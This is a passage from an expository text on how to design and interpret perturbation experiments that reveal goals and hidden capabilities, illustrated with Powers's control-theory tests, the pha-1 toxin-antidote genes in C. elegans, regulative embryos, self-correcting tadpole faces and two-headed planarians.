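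The formula depends on the steps being independent, and often they aren't. If a system either understands a task and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, then an 80% success rate per step is also an 80% success rate for the whole task. An experimenter therefore can't work backwards from an overall score of 11% to a per-step rate of 80% without checking how the failures are distributed.

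The formula also assumes that the system cannot correct its mistakes. Suppose it notices each failed step and can try it once more, again with a 0.8 chance of success. It then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time, so it completes the task with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, compared with 11% without retries. A test that ends at the first mistake would not reveal the system's ability to correct mistakes.

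An all-or-nothing score is still right for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a lock will open gains little from learning that three of the four digits were correct. But a low score shows only that the system seldom completes the task, not how close it comes.

### Choosing and reporting a window

An experimenter can choose the duration by asking how long the slowest plausible response would take. Many responses approach their full size gradually, so that the fraction visible after a time t is

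1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ, the *time constant*, is the time the response takes to reach about 63% of its full size. If τ is 10 days, an observer sees about 10% of the response after one day and 95% after 30 days. The barium worms did not follow this curve, because they got much worse before they recovered. For them a better guide would have been the time that a planarian normally takes to regrow a head after losing it.

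Levin and Resnik characterize agents partly by how far their goals can extend in space and time, which they call a *cognitive light cone*. On that view, a measurement window much shorter than a goal's timescale is likely to miss the goal. Experimenters usually don't know the timescale beforehand, so a small pilot study that runs for much longer than seems necessary can help.

Experimenters can choose the other parts of the window by working out where rival explanations predict different results. A test of whether an animal has learned something should include at least one condition that gives it a reason to use the knowledge. If the question is whether a system is regulating a variable, the experimenter should record both the variable and what the system is doing to regulate it. Measurements need to be frequent enough to catch a temporary change, and keeping the results for individuals and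 steps separate still allows them to be averaged later.

Researchers can rarely afford to observe subjects for longer, test more conditions, measure more variables and detect smaller effects all in one experiment. Longer experiments also lose more subjects. In an experiment that kept worms in barium, some worms died and others split in two, and the researchers sampled only the barium-exposed worms that had not split. A report should therefore state how many subjects began, how many dropped out and why, how long the observation lasted, which conditions and variables it covered, and the smallest effect the measurements could have detected.

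Levin and Resnik describe the detection of agency as fallible and dependent on the observer. Much of that dependence causes no problems if observers state their measurement windows. "Planarians cannot cope with barium" and "planarians adapt to barium" contradict each other, but one observer can report that the worms lost their heads within days and another that most had new ones after 23 days, and both can be right. Similarly, "rats don't learn a maze without a reward" was a poor summary of the first ten days of Tolman and Honzik's experiment. A report that the rats' errors fell only a little over ten daily runs without food would still have been true on day 12.

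## How to design a perturbation experiment and read its result

A good perturbation experiment starts with a prediction of what would happen if the system had no relevant ability. Powers built his test for the controlled variable around such a prediction. In 1973 he illustrated it with a soldier standing at attention, one arm hanging by his side. An observer suspects that the soldier is holding the arm there. If he isn't, a sideways force equal to the weight of 1 kilogram should swing it out to about 30 degrees from the vertical. The observer applies the force, and the arm moves only 1 degree.

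By the compensation formula, the soldier has cancelled about 97% of the expected movement. The expected 30 degrees already allows for gravity, which pulls any raised arm back down. When the arm has moved only 1 degree, gravity supplies roughly 30 grams of the resistance, so his muscles must supply the other 970.

The same approach works for skills as well as goals. The whole procedure has six steps:

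1. Name the suspected goal state or skill precisely enough that the guess could turn out to be wrong.
2. Work out what a system without it would do when disturbed.
3. Apply disturbances of several sizes.
4. Measure how much of the expected effect the system cancels or, for a skill, how often it succeeds.
5. Block the route by which the system seems to be doing this, and check that the ability disappears.
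6. Repeat the test on a control that lacks the supposed ability.

### Finding out what a system is controlling

The first guess about a goal is often slightly wrong. In Powers's example, the soldier is then ordered to point at a passing helicopter. Brief pushes still barely move his arm, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways. The drift would count as a failure if he were trying to keep his arm still, but it is what an observer should expect if he is trying to keep it pointed at the helicopter. The observer can test this second guess by radioing the pilot to change course. Powers advises revising the definition of the controlled quantity until the observed change is as small as possible compared with the predicted one.

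Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, describes a version for two people and two rubber bands knotted together. Each person hooks a finger through one end, and one tries to keep the knot over a dot while the other pulls. Every movement of the puller's finger immediately produces a matching movement of the other person's. An observer might think the other person was copying the puller, because with identical bands, copying and keeping the knot over the dot produce the same movements. Giving the puller a stiffer band would distinguish the two explanations. A copier would still match the puller's distance from the dot and let the knot drift, while someone keeping the knot over the dot would pull further.

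A tracking experiment that Powers published in 1978 shows how to find a controlled variable among several candidates. Four short bars, or cursors, moved up and down side by side on a screen. The computer added a different, smoothly varying random disturbance to each one. A single handle moved all four cursors by the same amount, but it moved the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The person using the handle had to pick any one cursor and hold it steady.

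Watching the handle alone doesn't reveal which cursor the person picked, because the handle affects all four all the time. Powers therefore calculated a stability factor for each cursor:

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance of the cursor's position. V_exp is the variance expected if the handle's movements were unrelated to that cursor's disturbance, and it equals the variance the handle alone would cause plus the variance the disturbance alone would cause. If the person is controlling the cursor, their handle movements oppose the disturbance, so V_obs is much smaller than V_exp and S is strongly negative.

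In simpler runs with a single cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9. At −4 the cursor's standard deviation is a fifth of the value expected without control, and at −9 it is a tenth. People held their chosen cursor just as steady when there were four on the screen. For the cursors they were not controlling, S ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to 0 in ten-minute runs. A mildly negative S in a short run is therefore weak evidence of control, since a handle can oppose a disturbance by chance for a minute.

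The people could see only the cursors, not the disturbances. Yet the handle's position usually correlated with the disturbance to the controlled cursor at more than 0.99 in absolute value, while the cursor itself had a correlation below 0.1 with both the handle and the disturbance. To check that people were relying on sight, Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, and it began to wander like the others. Covering any of the other three made no difference. Those three also served as experimental controls, because the same person was moving them with the same handle at the same time.

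In a similar online demonstration, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the player deliberately moves one of three characters on a screen. The computer identifies that character by continuously correlating each character's movements with the disturbance applied to it.

These are easy cases, because the experimenter built the whole environment. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes requirements for the test that include knowing what participants can sense, how they can act on it, and what is disturbing them. Researchers have applied models of this kind to catching a fly ball and to choosing nurses' work schedules. A scheduler's goals are much harder to list in advance than the positions of four cursors, so the experimenter is more likely to miss the right one.

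### Why one size of disturbance is not enough

Heater B from the earlier example adds 9 degrees of heating for each degree by which its room falls short of 21. Suppose that it can add at most 25 degrees, and that the room starts at 20. If the weather then turns colder by various amounts, the results are as follows:

| Fall in the temperature the room would have without heating | Fall in the room's actual temperature | Compensation |
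| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 degrees | 0.2 degrees | 90% |
| 10 degrees | 1 degree | 90% |
| 20 degrees | 4 degrees | 80% |
| 30 degrees | 14 degrees | 53% |

A thermometer with half-degree errors would probably miss the effect of the smallest disturbance. The two largest disturbances push the heater to full power. After that, each further degree of cold lowers the room's temperature by a whole degree, as it would in heater A's room.

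How long a disturbance lasts can matter as much as its size. Powers describes a driver holding a car door open at 30 degrees against a steady push of 5 kilograms. If the driver's arm pulls back with 100 kilograms of force for each degree the door moves, the door moves only 0.05 degrees. When tiring muscles have reduced this resistance by 99%, to 1 kilogram per degree, the door has still moved only 5 degrees. At 0.1 kilograms per degree, it has moved 50 degrees and is fully open. Someone watching the door would report a sudden collapse, but measuring the muscles would have revealed the gradual weakening much earlier.

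### Active correction and passive return

A ball in a bowl rolls back after a push, and a room with a thermostat warms up again after someone briefly opens a window. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recount how the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished such cases. He considered a homing torpedo goal-directed because, when the target ship moves, parts of the torpedo respond by turning the rudder. The ball has no parts organized in this way, so it only looks goal-directed.

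An experimenter who knows the shape of the bowl and the strength of the push can calculate where the ball will go. If the calculation includes every passive force, the ball will go where predicted, so its compensation is zero. If the experimenter instead calculates what the push would do on a flat table, where the ball would roll away, the ball in the bowl will wrongly seem to cancel nearly all of the disturbance.

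With an embryo or an animal, nobody may know all the passive forces. Then the experimenter needs disturbances to which active and passive systems respond differently:

| Further disturbance | Ball in a bowl | Room with a thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off the power | Still rolls back after a push | Cools and stays cool |
| Warm the temperature sensor | Has no sensor | Heating stops, although the room is getting colder |
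| Change the setting | Has no setting, and its resting place moves only if someone tilts or reshapes the bowl | Settles at the new temperature |
| Apply a lasting change (tilt the bowl or leave a window open) | Settles at the new lowest point | Uses more fuel and stays near the set temperature |

None of these is decisive by itself. The float valve in a toilet cistern regulates the water level without electricity, because the water provides the energy. Holding the float still quickly reveals this regulation, since the water then stops at the wrong level or doesn't stop at all. Cutting off the power is also drastic for an animal, and if it loses an ability under anaesthetic, it will have lost many others at the same time.

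A pendulum that hangs freely returns to the bottom of its swing with no help, but a pendulum can also be actively controlled. In *Inverted Pendulum*, Powers (1998) simulated one on a motorized cart with sensors. The cart controlled the bob's position relative to a point that the user could move with a mouse. Moving that point is a much better test for control than pushing the bob, because a freely hanging pendulum can settle in only one place.

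Another possible disturbance is to reverse the effect of the system's actions, so that its corrections make the error worse. In one of Powers's 1978 experiments, the handle worked backwards near the middle of the screen. People learned to cross the reversed region as fast as they could, to where the handle worked normally again. A simple simulated controller behaved the same way under the same conditions. In the reversed region, each correction increases the error, which calls for a larger correction in the same direction, until the handle has left the region. Without the simulation as a control, an experimenter could easily have credited the people's movements to insight into an unfamiliar problem.

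### The gene that seemed to build a throat

The effect of removing part of a system depends on the parts that remain. Biologists misread one such experiment, on the *pha-1* gene of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for more than two decades. In the standard laboratory strain, embryos without a working copy of the gene fail to form a proper pharynx, or throat, and die. Researchers identified the gene in the early 1990s, presumably as one that makes throat cells develop, according to *A Maternal-Effect Toxin Affects Epithelial Differentiation and Tissue Mechanics in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Lehmann and Pohl, 2021). In the initial model, its protein was a "master regulator" of the throat, according to *The analysis of living systems can generate both knowledge and illusions* (Jose, 2020).

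Researchers then found that embryos without *pha-1* survive if they also have certain mutations in one of three other genes, including *sup-35*. In 2009, *A Mechanistic Basis for the Coordinated Regulation of Pharyngeal Morphogenesis* interpreted *sup-35* as a gene that inhibits *pha-1*. If so, too much *sup-35* should do the same damage as too little *pha-1*, and extra copies were indeed highly toxic to ordinary worms. This result fit the interpretation, but extra copies would also be toxic if *sup-35* made a poison.

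The answer came from a project unrelated to throats. In *A maternal-effect selfish genetic element in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Ben-David, Burga and Kruglyak (2017) used repeated crosses to move a genetic marker from the laboratory strain into DL238, a wild strain from Hawaii. Stretches of the laboratory strain's DNA persisted on a chromosome where the crosses should have eliminated them. When they crossed the two strains, the offspring were healthy, but about a quarter of the next generation died as embryos.

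They then mated the hybrids with DL238 worms. When the hybrid was the mother, 49% of the embryos died, but only 1% died when it was the father, so the damage came through the egg. The team also sequenced DL238 and found that it has no *pha-1* gene, although it grows a throat and lives well. It has no working *sup-35* either.

Ben-David and colleagues concluded that *sup-35* makes a toxin, which the mother puts into her eggs, and that *pha-1* makes the antidote, which each embryo must produce from its own copy of the gene. When a hybrid mother fertilizes herself, all her embryos receive the toxin, but a quarter inherit no antidote gene. Biologists call such a pair a selfish genetic element, because it spreads by killing offspring that don't inherit it.

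This explanation predicts that embryos without *pha-1* will survive if their mothers make no toxin. The team tested it by counting dead embryos in the second generation of several crosses. They used a version of the laboratory strain that lacked another, previously known toxin-antidote pair, because that pair would also have killed some embryos.

| Strains crossed | Embryos that died in the second generation |
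| --- | --- |
| Laboratory strain and DL238 | 25.15% of 855 |
| The same, with *sup-35* disabled in the laboratory strain | 1.40% of 576 |
| The same as the first cross, with extra copies of *pha-1* in both strains | 1.49% of 268 |
| Laboratory strain and QX1211, a wild strain from California | 23.9% of 355 |
| The same, with *sup-35* disabled in the laboratory strain | 0 of 290 |

The original observation, that removing *pha-1* prevents the throat from forming, was correct and repeatable, but the inference that the gene's function is to build throats was wrong. The experiment lacked a suitable control, a worm without the toxin, in which removing *pha-1* does no harm.

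The damage was also misleading because it seemed so specific. A gene whose loss ruins one organ looks more like that organ's regulator than a gene whose loss ruins everything. Lehmann and Pohl had planned to use the mutants to study how a defective throat affects the sense organs, but they noticed that the embryos' outer layer was also abnormal. One stage of the body's lengthening took 92 minutes instead of 61, and only 5% of the mutants they examined had a normal shape. They dropped their original plan and studied the outer layer.

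Geneticists now know to look for this trap. In *Divergent C. elegans toxin alleles are suppressed by distinct mechanisms*, Zdraljevic, Walter-McNeill and colleagues (2026) could not breed worms that lacked a gene they later named *amrl-1*, so the gene was either essential for survival or an antidote. After deleting a nearby toxin gene, they could delete *amrl-1* as well, which showed that it was an antidote.

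Removing a part can also have too little effect to show what the part does. Jose cites a disagreement among zebrafish researchers, who got different results when they temporarily blocked a gene's products than when they edited the gene itself. This may be partly because cells respond to some mutations by changing the activity of other genes. So a part may have been doing something even if the animal manages without it.

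### What a success and a failure are worth

Suppose that animals with a certain skill pass a test 60% of the time, and that animals without it pass 2% of the time by luck. A new animal takes the test. The rule for updating the odds that it has the skill is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result | capable) / P(result | incapable).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the result is under the two hypotheses. For a success it is 0.60/0.02, or 30. For a failure it is 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41.

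If we start with a 50% probability that the animal has the skill, a success raises it to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%. It takes four failures to outweigh one success. Success is the stronger evidence because incapable animals hardly ever pass, while capable animals often fail. If a sceptic starts with a probability of 1%, one success raises it to only 23%, but a second raises it to 90%.

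A failure can also be more informative than a success. If capable animals pass a test 99% of the time and incapable ones pass 30% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that an animal is capable by only 3.3, but a failure divides them by 70. This test is therefore useful for showing that an animal lacks the skill, while a test that is hard to pass by luck is better for showing that it has the skill.

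These calculations require both pass rates. The control gives the rate for incapable animals. Without a control, an experimenter who assumes this rate is 2% when it is really 20% will multiply the odds by 30 instead of 3. The pass rate for capable animals is usually harder to find, because it requires animals that everyone agrees have the skill.

Multiplying the ratios for several tests also assumes that the results are independent, given whether the animal has the skill. Ten independent failures would divide the odds by nearly 8,000. But if the animal failed all ten tests because it was afraid of the apparatus, we learn little more from all ten than from the first. Repeating a test under varied conditions is therefore usually more informative than repeating it unchanged.

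### When something never happens

An experimenter who runs many trials without a single success can put an upper limit on the success rate. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

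p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no successes in 300 trials, the limit is about 1%, because any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such experiments.

In the last cross of the worm experiment, for example, none of the 290 embryos died, so the upper limit on the death rate is 3/290, or about 1%. This is overwhelming evidence against the 25% death rate expected if embryos without *pha-1* always died, because the chance of seeing no deaths at that rate is less than one in 10³⁵. It is not evidence that the death rate was unusually low, because between 0.4% and 1% of embryos died in the parent strains, and zero deaths in 290 is unsurprising at those rates.

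A success rate below 1% can still matter if someone can keep trying and needs only one success. A system that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 22% chance of failing all 300 trials in an experiment, but a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred runs by rats that never find food would put no limit on how well they would do after finding it.

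### Did the disturbance reveal the capability or create it?

In another experiment, Powers asked people to hold constant some aspect of the four-cursor display other than the position of a single cursor. Most were baffled at first, and some stayed baffled until he gave them broad hints. They found it easy once they saw that they could, for example, keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. It is unclear whether the hints revealed an ability these people already had or gave them a new one. The same question arises whenever a language model does better after fine-tuning.

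How strongly a success indicates a hidden capability depends partly on how much information the perturbation supplied. Suppose we want to know whether someone remembers the four-digit code of a lock. If they open it on the first try after we offer them money, they almost certainly knew the code, because the offer contained no digits and a guess would work only once in 10,000 tries. If we instead tell them the first three digits, a guess would work once in 10 tries, so a success is weak evidence that they remembered anything.

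A hint should be judged by how much information it gives about the answer, regardless of its length. For example, "It is the year the war ended" contains no digits, but it gives the whole code to anyone who knows some history. Powers's hints probably contained nothing about how to move the handle, so the skill of steering was there already, but they may well have supplied the idea of watching the distance between two cursors.

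How quickly the ability appears is another clue. If it appears sooner than the system could plausibly have learned it, as it did in Tolman and Honzik's rats, the disturbance probably revealed it. The threshold depends on how fast that kind of system learns, since some animals learn to avoid a poisonous food after one bad experience. A slow response doesn't prove that the ability was learned, because the response itself may take time to carry out. The flatworms in barium needed weeks to grow new heads because growing a head takes roughly that long.

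An experimenter should also check for transfer, or success on problems that the disturbance did not cover. A pupil who sees ten worked equations and then solves only those ten has probably memorized the answers. A pupil who also solves equations of a different form has a more general ability, but may have acquired it from the examples. Transfer is therefore stronger evidence against memorization than it is evidence of when the ability arose.

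The most direct check is to apply the same disturbance to a naive system that has had no chance to acquire the capability. Suppose a hint raises the success rate from 10% to 70% in experienced animals and from 5% to 15% in naive ones. The hint adds 60 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so most of the improvement depended on something the experienced animals already had. If both groups had reached 70%, the simplest explanation would be that the hint taught them the task.

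The naive group has to resemble the experienced one in everything except the knowledge being tested. A rat in a maze for the first time doesn't know the layout, but it may also be frightened, and fear could make it slower to respond to food. A better comparison would be a rat that had spent the same number of days in a different maze. It would be just as used to running through corridors and would lack only knowledge of the layout.

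## Embryos and regenerating animals under disturbance

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle and left it attached to the other. The surviving cell kept dividing and often produced half an embryo, with a mass of dead material in place of the other side. Roux concluded that the first division gives each cell its own share of the instructions, so a cell destined for the right side can build only the right side. Some of his half-embryos later rebuilt the missing side, but he treated that as a separate repair process.

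A few years later the German zoologist Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos in sea water until some of the cells separated. He expected half-embryos like Roux's, and through the first evening he seemed to be getting them, because each separated cell divided as it would have beside its partner. By the next morning, the half-balls of cells had closed up into small whole ones, and many of these became small but complete larvae.

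If each cell's fate were fixed, both experiments should have produced half-embryos. The results might have conflicted because frogs and sea urchins differ, or because killing a cell disturbs the embryo differently from removing it. Later experiments on frogs separated these explanations. In 1895 the American biologist T. H. Morgan killed one cell as Roux had, but then turned some of the eggs upside down, which let the contents of the living cell shift. Some of the inverted eggs formed whole embryos of half the usual size. In 1910 J. F. McClendon sucked one cell out completely, and the other could form a whole embryo. Frog cells therefore have the capability that Roux thought they lacked. The dead cell had kept the living cell from using this capability, probably by holding it in the position and arrangement of half an embryo.

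Driesch's result has limits. The first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each of the four cells gets some of both the upper and the lower material. The third division separates upper cells from lower ones, and the upper cells by themselves form little more than a hollow ball covered in tiny hairs. Hans Spemann tied newt eggs in two with a loop of hair and found that a half became a whole animal only if it included part of one region of the egg. A half without any of that region became a lump of belly tissue. In sea squirts, isolated cells mostly make only the parts they would have made in the whole embryo. Biologists now explain a cell's fate by the material it inherits from the egg and the signals it gets from its neighbours, and how much each matters depends on the species and the stage of development.

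### Salamanders with oversized cells

In the 1930s and 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser, a biologist at Princeton, studied salamanders with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Most animals have two sets. Chilling a newly laid newt egg can stop it from discarding a spare set, which leaves the embryo with three. Fankhauser also examined larvae with as many as five. Cell volume is roughly proportional to the number of sets, so a cell with five sets has about 2.5 times the normal volume.

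The organs of Fankhauser's salamanders were close to the usual size and contained fewer cells, about 40% of the usual number in animals with five chromosome sets. If development were a fixed series of cell divisions, the number of cells would have stayed the same and every organ in those animals would have had 2.5 times its normal volume, making it about 36% larger in each dimension. Some animals come close to this pattern, such as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has an almost invariable number of body cells and is visibly larger than normal in strains with four chromosome sets.

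The tubes of the kidney show the adjustment most clearly. Levin (2023) recounts in *Bioelectric networks* that the salamanders built them from fewer, larger cells. Normally several cells side by side enclose the channel, but in the most extreme cases a single cell bends around it. Levin and Resnik describe these as two different mechanisms for the same result, one relying on communication between cells and the other on the bending of a cell's internal skeleton. Their description is fair, but it doesn't explain how the tissue comes to use one or the other. Both mechanisms might arise if cells stop multiplying when a tube reaches a certain width and stick to whatever they touch.

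Fankhauser's larvae did not compensate for every change. Those with only one set of chromosomes were usually stunted and swollen, and most died early. Their smaller cells may not be the main reason, since they also had no second copy of a gene to cover for a defective one.

### Tadpoles whose faces straighten out

Fankhauser's disturbance was present from the start of development. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) tested whether an animal can correct a structure it has already built wrongly. They injected RNA into one cell of two-cell frog embryos to disable a pump that moves hydrogen ions, which left one side of the tadpoles' faces abnormal. They then tracked 32 landmarks on the top and bottom of each head as the tadpoles grew.

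As a normal tadpole grows, its face lengthens and its eyes, nostrils and jaws move slightly relative to one another. The displaced organs made large movements that normal tadpoles never make. A fixed set of movements would have carried a displaced eye only its usual short distance, leaving it about as far out of place as before. According to the university's account, *Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012), one tadpole photographed in its first weeks had a nearly flat gill arch, a deformed jaw and a misplaced right eye. After more than four months, the arch was curved, the jaw was U-shaped and the eye was level with the other one. Jaws and gill arches recovered best. Eyes and noses improved, but not all reached the normal shape and position.

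The researchers hypothesized that each organ detects its distance and angle from a stable reference point, perhaps the brain, by exchanging signals with it. Measurements of shape alone cannot confirm this. One way to test it would be to displace the reference point and see whether the jaws and eyes settle in the correct positions relative to its new location.

To test how general the ability is, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues tried four other kinds of disturbance in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019). They compared the tadpoles at stage 45, when feeding begins, and at stage 49, still before the change into a frog. At most 10% of untreated tadpoles had malformed facial cartilage at any stage.

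| Treatment of the embryo | Facial cartilage at stage 45 | Facial cartilage at stage 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors | More than 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| A molecule that hinders the formation of cartilage | About 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| Alcohol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | At least 90% severely malformed or missing | At least 90% severely malformed or missing |

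The thioridazine tadpoles improved most. Their eyes' average difference from the normal ratio of length to width fell from 0.20 to 0.07 on the left and from 0.17 to 0.06 on the right. Assuming the eyes would otherwise have stayed as misshapen as they were at stage 45, the compensation was about 65% on both sides. The nostrils went from more than 10 degrees out of line to less than 3. Deaths among the worst cases can't explain all of this improvement, because most of the individually tracked tadpoles whose eyes were misshapen early on matched untreated ones by stage 50, though some corrected only one eye.

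Thyroid hormone controls how frogs rebuild their faces during metamorphosis, so the tadpoles might have been starting that process early. Pinet and colleagues blocked production of the hormone, and the faces still improved. They then compared gene activity in thioridazine-treated and normal heads and found more activity in a gene for prolactin, another hormone. In the brain, this activity was three times the normal level at stage 45 and five times at stage 47.

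To test whether prolactin mattered, researchers gave the tadpoles a drug that mimics dopamine, which should reduce prolactin. The nostrils no longer moved back into line, although the eyes still recovered their shape. The drug also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles with normal faces. The same process may maintain normal faces and repair abnormal ones, or the drug may disturb growing faces for an unrelated reason.

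The team also found more activity in two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells, as expected in remodelling tissue. But these genes were also more active in the ICI 118,551 tadpoles, which hardly improved, so switching them on is evidently not enough to repair the tissue. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot make it from nothing.

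### Faces that stay deformed

A later study from the same laboratory found a counterexample to that account, which implies that a tadpole can correct any facial defect as long as the parts are there. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed some embryos to thioridazine and others to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, then moved both groups to clean water at the same stage, long before the first measurements.

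The thioridazine tadpoles largely recovered, though parts of the jaw remained slightly too narrow. The ivermectin tadpoles' jaws got narrower as the animals grew, and one measure of jaw width worsened in every individual. Their eyes had a normal shape at stage 45 but an abnormal one by stage 49. Someone who saw only the ivermectin tadpoles would have no reason to think that tadpoles can repair their faces.

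The groups differed most clearly in their nerves. At stage 45, every ivermectin tadpole visibly had too few, while nearly all the thioridazine tadpoles had too many. Jones and colleagues suggest that nerves may help start or coordinate the repair, but the two drugs differ in many other ways. For example, ivermectin also made the tadpoles move less, and since muscles change shape with use, inactivity might explain some of the failure. Each face measurement also came from a single batch of 24 to 30 animals per treatment. An experiment that reduced the nerves of thioridazine tadpoles without changing their movement would test the suggestion better.

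### Eyes on the tail

In the face experiments, the tadpole's tissues had to restore the usual arrangement. A tadpole with an eye grafted onto its tail instead has to use an arrangement that probably none of its ancestors had. The eye should be useless if a brain can use visual signals only when they arrive through the normal optic nerve.

In *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017) transplanted the tissue that would become an eye from one embryo to a site towards the tail end of another, and later removed the host's own eyes. The grafts became well-formed eyes with lenses, but fewer than 5% grew nerves into the host. They then raised some of the animals in zolmitriptan, a drug approved for human use that activates certain serotonin receptors. In 40% of 38 treated animals, nerves from the graft spread through the tail fin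 and trunk.

In the main test, each tadpole swam in a dish lit half in red and half in blue, and received a mild electric shock whenever it was in the red. The colours swapped sides during training, so a tadpole could not avoid shocks by staying in one part of the dish. After 20 minutes of training and a 90-minute rest, it had five minutes to choose between the colours without shocks. Each tadpole went through this cycle six times, and counted as having learned if it spent an average of less than 30% of its time in the red over the last three choice periods. A second test checked whether tadpoles would swim in the same direction as a pattern of triangles rotating beneath them.

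| Tadpoles | Learned to avoid red | Followed the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With normal eyes | 76% | 80% |
| Blind | 5% | 38% |
| Blind, with an untreated tail eye | 11% | 32% |
| Blind, with a tail eye that grew nerves after drug treatment | 33% | 57% |

Popular accounts tend to leave out the third row. Tadpoles with an untreated tail eye did not do significantly better than blind ones. Of the 24 animals that had grown extra nerves, 8 learned, a clearly higher rate than among blind tadpoles but less than half the rate among those with normal eyes. The evidence from the pattern test is weaker. The p-value of 0.04 for the comparison with blind tadpoles counts only differences in the predicted direction, and counting both directions would double it to 0.08.

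The experiment also lacked a useful control, because Blackiston and colleagues did not test learning in blind tadpoles that had received the drug but no graft. The drug doesn't seem to improve learning in general, since tadpoles with normal eyes learned somewhat less often with it than without it. But tadpoles can detect some light without eyes. *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* cites earlier work in which eyeless tadpoles responded to changes in the colour of light, possibly through the pineal gland, a light-sensitive organ in the head. This sense evidently gave the untreated blind tadpoles little help, and it is unknown whether the drug would have made it more useful.

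How the signals reach the brain is also unclear. The researchers labelled the graft with a fluorescent protein but saw no labelled nerves in the brains of 20 animals. They suggest that the information may travel through the spinal cord or through nerves in the skin, much as some blind people learn to recognize objects from a camera that stimulates the tongue. The drug promoted nerve growth, but it contained no information about red light or shocks. If the tail eye is responsible for the improvement, the tadpoles' nervous systems could already use signals from an unfamiliar source once those signals reached them.

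### Worms that go on growing two heads

A planarian that loses both ends normally regrows a head at the front and a tail at the back. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (Durant, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which researchers cut worms this way and briefly blocked their gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. Some fragments grew a head at each end.

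The researchers then cut the heads off these worms in plain water. The worms grew two heads again, and kept doing so after further cuts, even though the drug was gone and their genes were unchanged. If a worm built its body by following its genes afresh each time, it should have returned to a single head. In the 2017 experiments by Durant, Morokuma and others, about a quarter of the treated fragments became two-headed. About a quarter of the treated worms that looked normal also became two-headed when the researchers cut them again in plain water.

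A related treatment changes the shape of the head rather than the number of heads. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes decapitated *Girardia dorotocephala* worms that were briefly exposed to a gap-junction blocker. Some regrew heads like those of three other planarian species, and the shape varied unpredictably from worm to worm. Their brains changed shape too.

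Part of the mechanism is molecular. Planarians use a protein called β-catenin to tell tail from head. Reducing it produces worms with two heads, and increasing it produces worms with two tails. How a temporary block has a lasting effect still needs explaining. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* proposes that tissues record what has happened to them in stable changes to their electrical circuits. In terms of goal states, the treatment would have changed the goal, much as turning a thermostat changes its target temperature.

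The worms' behaviour fits this proposal, but a network of genes and ion channels with two stable states, like a light switch, could also keep a worm two-headed without containing anything like a plan of a body. Similarly, "target morphology", the term for the shape at which a worm stops regrowing, doesn't explain why growth stops there if that shape is the only evidence for the target.

Durant and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test the idea more rigorously. A researcher would use radiation to kill half the stem cells in a round-headed planarian, replace them with stem cells from a pointed-headed species, wait for the two kinds to mix, and cut off the head. They point out that no existing model predicts which head shape would grow back, or whether growth would ever stop. If a theory of target morphology correctly predicted the result in advance, that would justify using the term.

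### The dispute over the word "intelligence"

Driesch himself went much further and concluded from his sea urchins that embryos must contain a non-physical guiding factor, which he called *entelechy*. He could not imagine a machine that would still be whole after someone cut it in half. He was right that clockwork can't do this, but wrong to rule out every other kind of mechanism. An embryo's cells each carry a full set of genes and respond to their neighbours, and a machine built that way can survive being divided.

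Many biologists have been wary of mental language for cells ever since. They often appeal to *Morgan's canon*, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan (not the Morgan of the frog eggs) published in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. He later added that a higher explanation is acceptable when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

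Levin objects in his 2022 paper that rating a system too low is as much an error as rating it too high. He places systems along an "axis of persuadability", according to the most effective way to change what they do. One can change a mechanical clock only by rearranging its parts, but one can give a thermostat a new setting, train a dog, and reason with a person. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams doesn't help anyone predict it, and treating a dog as clockwork would mean adjusting its nerves one at a time to teach it to sit. Levin wants to decide where a system belongs by experiment, comparing how much prediction and control each approach gives for the effort. He and Resnik therefore reject both Morgan's canon, which they see as a deliberate bias towards low estimates, and the opposite bias.

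They are right that a low estimate can lead researchers to overlook abilities. If biologists had accepted Roux's result as final, they would have missed what frog cells can do. But researchers can avoid that mistake by testing for abilities without describing them in mental terms. McClendon did so with a pipette, and he needed only to suspect that the dead cell had interfered with the living one's development.

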